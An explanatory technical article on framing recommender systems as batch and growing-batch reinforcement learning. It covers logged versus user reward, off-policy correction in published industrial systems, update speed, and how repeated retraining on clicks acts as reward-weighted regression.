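# Recommender systems as batch reinforcement learning without the user's own reward

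## What is a recommender system, and what is batch reinforcement learning?

A recommender system is software that decides which items to show a particular person, such as the next video, the posts in a feed, or the products on a shop's front page. It does much the same job as a search engine, but uses the person's profile and situation in place of a typed query (Castells and Jannach, 2023, *Recommender Systems*). Castells and Jannach trace the field to the early 1990s. Tapestry, an email filter that Xerox PARC built in 1992, used other readers' opinions of a message. In 1994, the GroupLens system began to recommend news items that like-minded readers had rated highly. Many researchers still use GroupLens's formulation of the problem, in which the algorithm has to predict the missing ratings in a mostly empty table with a row for each user and a column for each item.

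In its general form the task needs only one function. Let $f(u,i)$ be a number for how useful item $i$ is to user $u$. The system should then show each user the item with the highest value:

$$i'_u = \arg\max_{i \in I} f(u,i)$$

The formula does not define "useful." GroupLens used a predicted rating. Castells and Jannach point out that the function can also include the provider's profit.

### One request, from start to finish

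When a viewer opens a video app, the app has to get back a list of videos within a few hundred milliseconds. The catalogue may hold a billion items, and a model good enough to rank them well is far too slow to score them all. Most large systems therefore work in stages, with the fast, crude ones first.

*OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance's Global E-Commerce Recommendation Foundation Team, 2026) gives the usual number of items at each stage. Candidate generation, also known as retrieval, picks thousands of items out of the billion. A light scoring model cuts the thousands to hundreds. A heavier model, with more information about each item and how it relates to the user, puts the hundreds in order. Many systems then re-rank the result to meet business objectives such as diversity, fairness and monetization (*E2E-GRec*, 2025). The quality of the retrieved set limits the performance of the whole system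 (*GRank*, 2025), because no ranking model can recover a video that retrieval missed. Some newer designs, such as OneRec, replace all these stages with a single generative model. The two designs can be treated alike here, since both take in a user and output a list.

The scoring step is easiest to see in a system whose owner has published it. X (2026), in the documentation of its "For You" feed, describes a neural network that reads a user's history and predicts, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen separate actions. Most are welcome ones, such as a like, a reply, a click or time spent on the post. Four are signs of annoyance: marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum,

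$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i),$$

in which actions such as likes and shares carry positive weights while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, keeps the top of the list and removes anything deleted, violent or spam. The documentation does not give the values of the weights, as the trade outlet PPC Land observed. An outsider can therefore see that a report counts against a post, but not how many likes it takes to cancel one.

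In the video app, the viewer skips the first video on the list, watches the second to the end and gives the third a thumbs up. For each video, the app adds a row to its log with the information it had about her at that moment, the video it showed and what she did. These rows are the training data for the next version of the model.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback is explicit when a person states a judgement, such as by giving stars or answering a survey. It is implicit when the platform infers a preference from behaviour such as clicks, purchases or minutes watched. Recommender research began with explicit ratings and has largely moved to implicit feedback, which users produce all day without being asked.

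Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. Castells and Jannach explain that in a typical research dataset, each cell of the user-item table either holds a 1 or is empty. An empty cell might mean that the user disliked the item or never came across it. Even a 1 is doubtful evidence that the user liked the item, because people buy things they turn out not to like. A feed log is somewhat less ambiguous, because the app records what it displayed and can tell items the user skipped from items it never showed.

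Researchers disagree about whether some feedback is explicit or implicit. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) classes a purchase as explicit feedback, while Castells and Jannach class it as implicit. A thumbs up is also hard to classify, because the viewer presses the button to express something but platforms tend to count it together with clicks. All recorded interactions, including clicks, likes, shares and time spent, are usually called engagement.

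### The same evening as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that uses the results of earlier choices to learn which actions collect the most reward over time. Its standard formal framework is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define one by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *MBCAL*, a paper from the Chinese search company Baidu, apply this framework to a feed, and their version fits the viewer's evening closely.

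The state is the viewer's situation when the system has to choose. Ideally it would include her actual interests, but nobody can observe those, so Wang and colleagues instead use every item she has seen in the session and her response to each. The action is the item the system shows her next, chosen from the candidates passed along by earlier stages. The reward is a number that depends on what she does. In their example, it is 0 for a skip, 1 for a click, and 5 for a click with a thumbs up.

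The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the viewer reached that state. If the state is her history, the next state is that history plus one more item and her response to it. The system already has the item, so only the response is uncertain. A model that predicts her responses therefore also predicts the transitions.

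A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the usually probabilistic rule the system uses to choose what to show a given user. In a system with several stages, the policy is the combined effect of all of them. A system that always shows the highest-scoring video also has a policy, which puts all its probability on that video.

What remains is to say how rewards at different times add up. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by a further factor of $\gamma$ for every step it lies in the future, and the aim of learning is a policy that makes the expected discounted total as large as possible:

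$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the last step of the session. To see the effect of $\gamma$, take Baidu's example rewards and suppose the system can open the session with either of two videos. The first earns a click and a thumbs up, but the viewer then skips the next two items, so the rewards are 5, 0, 0. The second earns a plain click and leads to another click and then a click with a thumbs up, so the rewards are 1, 1, 5. Opening with the first video is worth 5 whatever the discount factor. Opening with the second is worth $1 + \gamma + 5\gamma^2$, which is 1 at $\gamma = 0$ and 5.95 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The two are equal at $\gamma = 0.8$, so the better policy opens with the first video when $\gamma$ is below 0.8 and with the second when it is above. A learner with $\gamma = 0$ is called myopic because it gives an action no credit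 for anything that happens later.

So far, "reward" has meant the logged reward, a number that the platform computes from recorded behaviour and that training increases. This differs from the user's own reward, which is how good the recommendation was for her, as she would judge it on reflection. The log does not normally contain her own reward.

A contextual bandit is a simpler model of the same situation. The learner sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward. The next context does not depend on that action. In the video app, this means treating every request as if it came from a new visitor, so what the system shows at 8:00 does not affect who arrives at 8:05. In a Markov decision process, the choice at 8:00 can change the state at 8:05. Lin and colleagues exclude bandits from their survey because bandits differ from full reinforcement learning.

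### Learning online, from a fixed log, and in growing batches

Textbook reinforcement learning is online. The policy acts, observes the result, adjusts, and acts again, so each update uses data that the current policy collected. A video app that learned this way would change its policy as responses came in, and a viewer's skip would affect the next recommendation.

In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, the learner doesn't interact with its environment during training. It receives a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states, and has to find the best policy it can from that log alone. The logging policy, which Levine and colleagues call the behaviour policy, is the earlier policy, or mixture of policies, that chose the actions in the log.

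Growing-batch reinforcement learning lies between the two. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which engineers deploy a fixed policy, use it to gather a batch of new data, add this to the earlier batches, update the policy on all the data, and repeat. Each cycle is a retraining round. Wang and colleagues divide a round into two alternating stages. In the first, the policy $\pi_k$ serves users without changing and produces a log $\mathcal{D}^{\pi_k}$. In the second, training on that log turns $\pi_k$ into $\pi_{k+1}$. They chose this setting because, in their experience, realistic recommender systems typically cannot update online.

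The log for the first round of training can come from a system that never used reinforcement learning. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a scheme in which the first policy is trained on logs from the controller that was already running, the second on logs from the first policy, and so on. Designers can choose to keep old logs in the training set, in which case the logging policy is a mixture of every version so far.

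"Off-policy" covers all methods that can learn from another policy's choices, including many that still collect new data as they go. "Batch" has two meanings in the literature, a single fixed log and a series of fresh ones. Levine and colleagues prefer "offline" for this reason, and a recent thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), uses it for the same reason. Here "batch" on its own means one fixed log, and "growing batch" means learning in rounds. In Interconnects' *Recommendations are a game* (2020), the reinforcement learning researcher Nathan Lambert called recommendation "a slowly updated batch reinforcement learning problem". Because it is "slowly updated", this is a growing batch problem. He added that in this game "our reward is not even in the loop", meaning the reward of the people watching.

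### The basic limit of a log

Every row in the log records a response to something the system showed. If it has never shown the viewer a documentary about cello makers, the log has no record of how she would respond to it. The model can only estimate her response from her responses to other videos and other people's responses to this one. Nearly all possible responses are unrecorded, because with a billion items in the catalogue and thousands retrieved per request, only a few in a million reach the scoring model, and fewer reach the screen.

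Levine and colleagues note that if the data contain no examples of a highly rewarding region, it may be impossible to discover that the region exists. Because an offline algorithm can do nothing about this, they assume that the data cover such regions adequately. They add in a footnote that they know of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

Even with decent coverage, a policy can improve on the old one only by acting differently, so training has to estimate what would have happened after choices that the logging policy made rarely or never. Levine and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an idealized case in which the log marks the correct action in every state. A policy learns to copy those actions and errs with probability $\epsilon$ in states like the logged ones. Over a session of $H$ steps, the best available upper bound on its expected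 number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one wrong choice can lead to a state unlike any in the log, where the error rate $\epsilon$ no longer applies and further mistakes follow. If the learner can instead run its own policy and get the correct actions for the states that policy reaches, the bound falls to $H\epsilon$. For a session of twenty videos and an error rate of one per cent, the bounds are 4 mistakes and 0.2 mistakes, ignoring a constant that both share. These are worst-case bounds, so a real system may do much better.

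Growing batches recover part of that advantage, because each deployment adds rows from the states that the new policy actually leads to, though without the correct answers that the idealized case supplies. But if the new model also ranks the documentary low, the next log will still have no row for it. Neither will the log after that, unless the platform sets aside some screen space for exploration, which means showing items that the current model does not rank highest in order to learn how people respond to them.

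## How is recommendation written as a batch reinforcement learning problem?

In a 2020 essay for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert described recommendation as slowly updated batch reinforcement learning and gave two ways to assign the roles of agent and environment. In the first, the application is the agent and the human is part of the state it acts on. In the second, the human is the agent, and her environment is the computer and the rest of the world. Lambert thought the first fits the formalism better, but he found the second "much more compelling", and the word "game" in his title refers to it.

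Batch reinforcement learning describes recommendation from the app's side. The app picks a video, records what the viewer does and receives a numerical reward. The log contains all of this, so engineers can use it to search for a policy that would earn more reward. This framing represents the viewer only through her past responses and leaves out what she hoped to get from watching.

In the second framing, the user makes the choices. She opens the app, skips one video, watches another and eventually goes to bed, and the reward is how well these choices serve her. Lambert calls that reward hard to model. The user's environment includes a system that engineers keep retraining on her choices and everyone else's, so the same tap on the same kind of video may lead to different recommendations next month. Lambert also includes the other people the user deals with in the loop, and concludes that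 no single entity could design an optimization that solves the whole network of interactions.

His remark that "our reward is not even in the loop" combines the two framings, taking the batch learner from the first and "our reward" from the second. It describes a system that keeps improving its policy by the logged reward, while the people whose behavior fills the log want something the learner never receives. Researchers who build these systems work in the first framing because only that one has a log to learn from.

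### The formal model

Lambert also wrote that, to his knowledge, the FAANG companies (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google) were not yet using reinforcement learning, and that teams of engineers decided the updates. He said TikTok might be an exception. But more than a year earlier, *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) had described a reinforcement learner that was already helping to choose videos on YouTube, which Google owns.

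Their model is a Markov decision process much like Baidu's. An action is a video, and a recommended video that the user does not click earns zero reward. The aim is again the highest expected cumulative reward:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{|\tau|} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that one user passes through, and $|\tau|$ is its length. For a batch learner the important part is the subscript $\tau \sim \pi$, which means that the average runs over trajectories that $\pi$ itself would produce. The learner has no such trajectories. It has a log,

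$$\mathcal{D} = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)\}, \qquad a_i \sim \beta(\cdot \mid s_i),$$

in which the logging policy $\beta$ chose the actions. At YouTube, $\beta$ mixes earlier versions of the model with other recommenders, some of them outside the researchers' control, and Chen and colleagues reweight the logged examples to make up for the mismatch.

A more recent version of the mapping comes from the Russian technology company VK. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, model a music feed that plays one track after another. The state is again the user's history, and the action is the next track. The reward is

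$$r_t = \mathbb{1}\{\text{like}_t\} + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\text{ratio}_t,$$

where the first term is 1 if the user likes the track and 0 otherwise, and $\text{ratio}_t$ is the share of the track that she heard. One like is therefore worth as much as ten tracks played to the end. The discount factor is 0.9, so a like that comes ten tracks later counts for about a third of a like now. When the user searches for a track herself, the event joins her history but does not count as an action, because the policy did not choose it.

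### What the symbols leave out

The largest omission is in the state. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a study of podcast recommendation at Spotify, write down explicitly what the recommender cannot see. In their model, a user's response on day $t$ is

$$Y_t = \psi(H_t, A_t, X_t, \omega, \xi_t).$$

The user's history up to day $t$ is $H_t$, the day's recommendations are $A_t$, and her context, such as her device or the day of the week, is $X_t$. Her type $\omega$ represents lasting preferences that the system can only infer, and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The state is the pair $(X_t, H_t)$, which contains all the information available to the recommender.

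The Markov assumption holds automatically when the state is the complete history, because the state leaves out no earlier record that could improve a prediction. But two listeners with identical histories may still be of different types, and the policy has to treat them alike. Because the type has no time subscript, recommendations in this model cannot change a listener's lasting preferences, though they can change what she does later through her history.

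A complete history is too long to use directly. Chen and colleagues compress it into a list of numbers with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and updates the list after each. They leave out every video that earned zero reward because, they reason, the user probably did not notice it. Their state is therefore the same whether a viewer ignored thirty football videos or was never offered any. Wang and colleagues at Baidu keep skipped items in the history, so their state can reflect this difference.

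The action is one of many millions of videos, and the policy has to give each a probability. Chen and colleagues assign every video $a$ a vector $v_a$ and use the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(s^\top v_a / T)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(s^\top v_{a'} / T)}$$

A video gets a high probability when its vector aligns with the user's state. The temperature $T$ controls how widely the policy spreads probability across videos, with a low value putting nearly all of it on the top ones. The denominator sums over every video in the catalogue, which is too many to compute each time, so training estimates the sum from a sample and the live system fetches only the highest-scoring videos.

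A page shows several videos at once, so strictly speaking the action is the whole page, or slate. A catalogue of a million videos allows about $3 \times 10^{53}$ different pages of ten, even ignoring their order. Chen and colleagues make the problem tractable by assuming that a user interacts with at most one video on the page, and that the expected return from a video does not depend on which others appear beside it. Under this objective, a page of ten near-copies of a good video scores as well as a page of ten different videos that are equally good.

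The learner also has less control over what the user sees than the formula implies. YouTube's model is one of many candidate generators that feed a separate ranking model, so its action is to nominate a video that the user may never see. Maystre and colleagues build this limit into their model. They assume that a user gets many recommendations each day, and they improve the rule for a single position on the page while holding all other rules fixed.

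The set of actions also changes. New videos arrive on YouTube constantly, the newest have the least feedback, and users' interests shift. A recommender may therefore have to change a lot between versions to keep up. Chen and colleagues conclude that this rules out a standard safeguard from robotics, which guarantees steady improvement by letting each new policy differ only slightly from the last. They also do not think anyone can simulate users realistically enough for a recommender to train in a simulator, as game-playing systems do. The system can only find out a recommendation's reward by showing it to a real person.

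The discount factor $\gamma$ reflects an assumption by Maystre and colleagues that each account has the same chance, $1-\gamma$, of closing on any given day, whatever the system recommends. Adding up rewards until the account closes then gives the same expected total as discounting them by $\gamma$ per day. A listener who gives up because of bad recommendations is modeled as keeping the account and playing nothing. The model leaves out the other people in Lambert's loop, since each trajectory belongs to one user.

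### One step or many?

Matveev and colleagues point out that a contextual bandit is the special case in which every trajectory has length one. Whether longer trajectories justify the added complexity is an empirical question. Maystre and colleagues thought it plausible that a myopic recommender is nearly optimal, because the best podcast to show someone might be the one she is most likely to play. They tested this in two live experiments on Spotify users.

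The control system recommended the podcast that the listener was most likely to stream if she saw it. The long-term system gave each podcast this score:

$$Q = P(\text{stream} \mid \text{shown}) \times \left(1 + \mathbb{E}[\text{return days} \mid \text{stream}]\right)$$

This is the expected number of days she will listen to the show because of the recommendation, including the first day. To estimate how often she will return, the researchers took people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier and counted on how many of the 59 days after discovering it each person came back. They fitted a linear model to predict this count from a listener's tastes.

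Suppose one show has a 10 per cent chance of being streamed and brings an average of one return day, while another has a 6 per cent chance and brings five. The control system picks the first, but the long-term system scores them at 0.20 and 0.36 and picks the second.

The first experiment ran for a week in twelve markets. Each user got one recommendation on the home-screen banner, from a pool of 3 to 74 shows that editors chose for the user's market. For about 37 per cent of users, the control and all three long-term variants picked the same show. Among the other 63 per cent, people who got the personalized long-term recommendation were less likely than the control group to stream the recommended show at all. But over the next 60 days, their group listened to the recommended show for 81 per cent more minutes than the control group and on 32 per cent more days. The predicted return days closely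 matched the observed ones, even though the researchers trained the model on discoveries from all over the app, including searches.

The 81 per cent covers only listening to the recommended show, some of which may have replaced other listening. The second experiment is a better guide to total listening. For nine weeks, Spotify changed the ranking of a whole row of podcast recommendations near the top of the home screen, with tens of thousands of shows eligible. In the eighth week, people in the long-term group spent 1.7 per cent more minutes listening to podcasts overall. Over the first six weeks, minutes spent on newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2 per cent. The number of users with at least one lasting discovery, a show they heard on three or more days and for at least two hours, rose by 5.4 per cent. The gains took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test would have understated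 them.

The multi-step model changes the recommendation for most people and works better on Spotify's own measure. That measure is still a logged reward, because a return day records that someone listened but not whether she was glad she did.

Maystre and colleagues got this result by relying on a specific assumption rather than a general-purpose algorithm. They assumed that a recommendation affects the future only through the listener's relationship with that particular show, because a single recommendation's effect on someone's total listening over the next 60 days is too small to distinguish from noise. The assumption makes the problem solvable, but it also means that a banner's score would not fall if the banner put someone off podcasts altogether.

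Other systems count reward over a shorter period. YouTube's learner adds up reward over 4 to 10 hours, so a video gets no credit for bringing the viewer back the next day. Maystre and colleagues cite two other recommenders with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation. At 0.4, a reward five recommendations away counts for one per cent of its value. Matveev and colleagues argue that some recent deployments, including the generative recommender OneRec, train the policy to agree with the platform's ranking model and do not optimize long-term reward. If they are right, a company can use reinforcement learning algorithms and still have something close to a bandit. Their own system is designed to maximize the total reward of a session, but they have tested it only offline, on a public dataset.

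### How slow is "slowly"?

Chen and colleagues collected data every few hours and updated the model many times before deploying a new version. During their live experiments, the newest training events were less than 24 hours old. This is a growing batch, with rounds that last between a few hours and a day.

A feed can still react to a click immediately. The click becomes part of the user's state, so the existing policy makes a different recommendation. The policy itself doesn't change until the next round.

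Some companies have made that wait much shorter. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that trains on user actions as they arrive. One program matches each action with the information the model used for the recommendation and sends the pair straight to the training machines. Those machines then copy the updated parts of the model to the machines that serve users.

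Most of Monolith's model consists of embeddings, which are vectors for individual users, items and other categories. Monolith copies the embeddings that have changed to the live model about once a minute. The neural network that combines the embeddings changes more slowly, and Monolith copies its weights once a day, when traffic is lowest.

Liu and colleagues measured the value of speed on a public week-long log of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then fed it the last two in pieces. They evaluated it by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

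| Update interval | AUC with updates (%) | AUC without updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Updating every five hours gives about two thirds of the gain, and updating every half hour instead of every hour adds almost nothing. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent over batch training, a far larger effect. But Liu and colleagues do not say how often the batch model was refreshed, so the result does not show how much updating every few minutes helps.

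Part of the remaining delay comes from moving the data. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest recommendation models take up more than 200 terabytes. In one of ByteDance's production systems, over 10 per cent of the embedding parameters change within ten minutes. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte table across a 100-gigabit network takes more than 26 minutes, and more updates accumulate in the meantime. To avoid the transfer, the paper proposes training small corrections on the serving machines.

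In accounts from 2026, recommender systems vary widely in how quickly they learn from new data. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes continuous training at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, on a live-streaming log that arrives in a 30-second sliding window and covers about 400 million users a day. *OneBar* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries in shopping-video feeds. It learns from new logs once a day, and engineers evaluate each new version before it goes live. *When to Retrain* (2026) cites industrial reports of pipelines that take hours to days, and of companies that choose fixed schedules because they are predictable. Its experiments partly support that choice, since retraining on a schedule is more robust than retraining in reaction to signs of trouble when the pipeline is slow.

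Some systems train continually but run reinforcement learning only at intervals. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns this way to predict users' interests from a continuous stream of data. The system's video-generation models are updated periodically in full batches. *TAGR* (2026), on Kuaishou's live-stream advertising, also combines continual training with intermittent updates that use a reward model, a second model that estimates how valuable a recommendation would be.

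The fastest of these systems therefore come close to textbook online learning, so Wang and colleagues' view that realistic recommenders typically cannot update online is too strong for them. If training uses a skip within 30 seconds and the new parameters reach the serving machines soon afterwards, that skip can affect the policy used for the same viewer later in the evening. However, the log still contains responses only to items the system showed, and shortening the rounds does not by itself change this.

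*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a system that sends new parameters from both supervised and reinforcement learning to its serving machines in real time. Its engineers consider exploration on live users too costly, so the reinforcement learner gets its rewards from a reward model. That model learns from responses to ads that people saw, then scores candidates that may never have been shown. Its scores for unshown ads are extrapolations from the log, so the policy still depends on logged data despite the real-time updates.

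Rewards also take time to arrive. Liu and colleagues note that a user may buy a product days after seeing it, so Monolith has to keep the details of the original recommendation on disk until the purchase. Spotify's return-day count takes two months, so the newest discovery it can use for training is 60 days old, however quickly the company copies parameters to its servers. A system that updates every minute can learn within minutes only from fast responses, such as clicks and skips.

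## Is a recommender that is only retrained on clicks doing reinforcement learning?

A hypothetical video company trains its recommender only on clicks. Every night it fits a model to that day's clicks to predict which video a given viewer will click next. In the morning the new model starts choosing what to show. Nobody at the company has picked a discount factor or run a reinforcement learning algorithm. The engineers would call this supervised learning, meaning that the model learns to reproduce recorded answers, and they would be right for any single night.

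Over many nights of retraining, it is less clear whether this is reinforcement learning, because yesterday's model determined which videos people could click. The company may be carrying out a known reinforcement learning algorithm without having chosen to. The algorithm is slow and short-sighted, and it only works if the company keeps some variety in what it shows.

### One retraining

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that served users today, and let $r(s,a)$ be the average logged reward when a user in state $s$ sees item $a$. If a click earns 1 and anything else earns 0, $r(s,a)$ is simply the click rate. For each state, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

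$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The logarithm is the usual measure of fit in supervised learning, and it rises as the model gives more probability to the logged choice. The weight $r$ is 0 for rows without a click, so those rows have no effect on training. Training on the remaining rows is ordinary next-click prediction, which Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, interpret as learning from a reward of 0 or 1.

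The probabilities have to sum to one, so the model can raise one item's probability only by lowering another's. A small increase in $\pi(a \mid s)$ adds $\pi_k(a \mid s)\,r(s,a)/\pi(a \mid s)$ per unit to the objective. At the maximum this ratio must be the same for every item, since otherwise shifting some probability would still help. The new probability is therefore proportional to the reward times the old probability:

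$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{r(s,a)\,\pi_k(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} r(s,a')\,\pi_k(a' \mid s)}$$

The denominator is the old policy's average reward in that state. An item's probability rises if its reward is above that average and falls if it is below it.

Suppose the old policy shows a football clip 80 per cent of the time and a cooking clip 20 per cent of the time. Viewers click the football clip on 5 per cent of showings and the cooking clip on 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the log has 40 football clicks and 20 cooking clicks, so the new model shows football two thirds of the time. Football still leads, although viewers click on cooking twice as often when they see it, because the old policy showed football four times as often. But the odds have moved from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1. They reach 1 to 1 after the second retraining and 1 to 2 after the third.

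It may seem odd that imitating clicked choices raises the number of clicks at all. Liang and Vlassis explain it with an inequality. The expected reward $J(\pi)$ of a new policy equals the average of $\frac{\pi}{\pi_k} r$ over the old policy's log. Any positive number $u$ is at least $1 + \log u$, and applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\pi) \;\geq\; J(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_k}\left[r(s,a)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)}\right].$$

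The right-hand side differs from the training objective only by terms that do not involve $\pi$, so the night's supervised training also raises a lower bound on expected reward. The two sides are equal when the policy is unchanged, so the best fit cannot do worse than the old policy, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The bound is tight only near the old policy. Liang and Vlassis, who worked at Netflix and Adobe, think this approach suits recommenders because the previous policy is usually decent and companies retrain often.

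Researchers have made the same argument about fine-tuning language models, which means training them further on selected examples. Qin and Springenberg (2025) make it in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves the bound when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, provided the new policy gives only answers that the old one could have produced.

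### The same rule, round after round

If the company serves users by sampling from each new policy and trains only on that policy's own log, every retraining multiplies by the reward again. After $n$ retrainings,

$$\pi_n(a \mid s) \propto r(s,a)^n\, \pi_0(a \mid s).$$

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items, where item $i$ earns reward $i$. The logging policy favours the worst items, showing item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$, so item 1 appears ten times as often as item 10. The best policy always shows item 10, but policy-gradient training that doesn't correct for the logging policy produces a policy that shows each item with probability proportional to its reward times its old probability. Chen and colleagues call the downside obvious, since the more often the old policy chose a poor item, the more the new one favours it. With their off-policy correction, the policy learns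 to show item 10 from the same log.

They stop after one retraining. The table extends the example by arithmetic from their formula and does not report results of theirs.

| Retrainings | Average reward | Most shown item | Its share (%) | Share of item 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 and 6 (tied) | 13.6 each | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7 | 16.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 8 | 19.3 | 12.6 |
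| 5 | 8.2 | 9 | 26.2 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 8.7 | 10 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| 11 | 9.3 | 10 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

So uncorrected training does find the best item, but item 10 becomes the most shown only after the seventh retraining and gets more than half the screen time only after the eleventh. A company that retrains daily would need a week to make item 10 the most shown. Keeping old logs in the training set slows learning. If the second retraining uses equal parts of the first two logs, average reward reaches 6.1 instead of 6.6.

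When only immediate reward counts, the rule raises the average reward in a given state by the variance of the reward divided by the old average. In the example, the first log has a mean of 4 and a variance of 6, so the gain is 1.5. The system improves because the old policy showed items of differing quality. As the good items displace the rest, there is less variety to learn from.

The rule also depends on where the company sets zero on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward leaves item 10 the best choice but lowers the ratio between the top two rewards from 10/9 to 20/19, so item 10 takes the lead only after the fourteenth retraining.

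### A known algorithm, with conditions

Researchers call this procedure reward-weighted regression. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal, which built on 1997 work by Dayan and Hinton. In each iteration, the learner collects a batch of experience with its current policy, then fits a new policy to it by supervised learning, weighting each action by the return that followed. This is growing-batch learning, and the video company does the same thing each night, though without using the word "return".

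The return is the discounted total of all later rewards, so the algorithm covers sequences as well as single clicks. The multi-step version of the rule is

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)\,\pi_n(a \mid s)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)},$$

where $Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_n$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi_n}(s)$ is the average of $Q^{\pi_n}$ over the actions that $\pi_n$ takes there. For a company that counts only the immediate click, $Q$ is the click rate and the earlier formula returns.

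Štrupl and colleagues prove that the expected return never falls from one iteration to the next, and that it rises in any state where the policy's actions differ in expected return. They also prove that repeating the update leads to an optimal policy. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error shrinks at least geometrically. With the ten items, the error shrinks geometrically because the odds of item 9 against item 10 fall by a tenth each round.

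The proof needs several conditions, and a real feed violates most of them. Rewards must be positive, and the first policy must give every action some chance. The learner must use fresh data from its current policy. It must also be able to represent any policy exactly, which a neural network of limited size cannot do for a billion videos. Štrupl and colleagues expect that such approximation allows convergence to a local optimum at best. Convergence is also slow. If two videos have click rates of 5.0 and 5.1 per cent, each retraining shifts the odds between them by only 2 per cent, so the better one needs about 35 rounds to double its odds, and by then the feed may be showing other videos.

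The result can also appear without a conventional feed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied image generators such as Midjourney, which produce four pictures for a request and let the user pick one. If developers train the next model only on the picked pictures, and users pick from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies a picture's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is a score for how much people prefer picture $x$, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With $K$ candidates, a round always multiplies a picture's probability by less than $K$, so by less than four when users choose from four pictures.

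Ferbach and colleagues then compare this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, in which a developer maximizes a learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the large-$K$ limit, $t$ rounds of retraining on picked pictures give exactly the policy that this method gives with a penalty weight of $1/t$, even though the retraining uses no reward scores or rejected pictures. This is strong evidence that selection by users can replace an explicit reinforcement learning step, but it is a theorem about an idealized model with unlimited capacity and fixed user tastes, not a measurement of Midjourney. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes change with exposure and find that an early leader eventually dominates.

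### What happens if the system always shows its favourite

The table assumes that the company samples from the model's probabilities. Many systems show the highest-scoring items instead, and this changes the outcome completely.

In the ten-item example, items 5 and 6 tie after the first retraining, and random variation in the log puts one slightly ahead. If item 5 leads and the system now always shows its top item, the next log contains only item 5, and a model fitted to that log gives item 5 all the probability. The same happens in every later round. Average reward stays at 5, or at 6 if item 6 had led, while the sampling system climbs past 9. Adding the older logs back doesn't help, because the new rows only extend item 5's lead. Štrupl and colleagues note more generally that their update leaves any deterministic policy unchanged.

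Real logs, such as YouTube's mixture, contain more variety than this. Chen and colleagues also cite an argument that a system that always picks one item at first and another later is, over the whole logging period, as good as one that randomizes between them. But that variation still depends on someone changing the system. When a single model always serves its top choice and trains on the clicks, retraining mostly confirms its existing choices.

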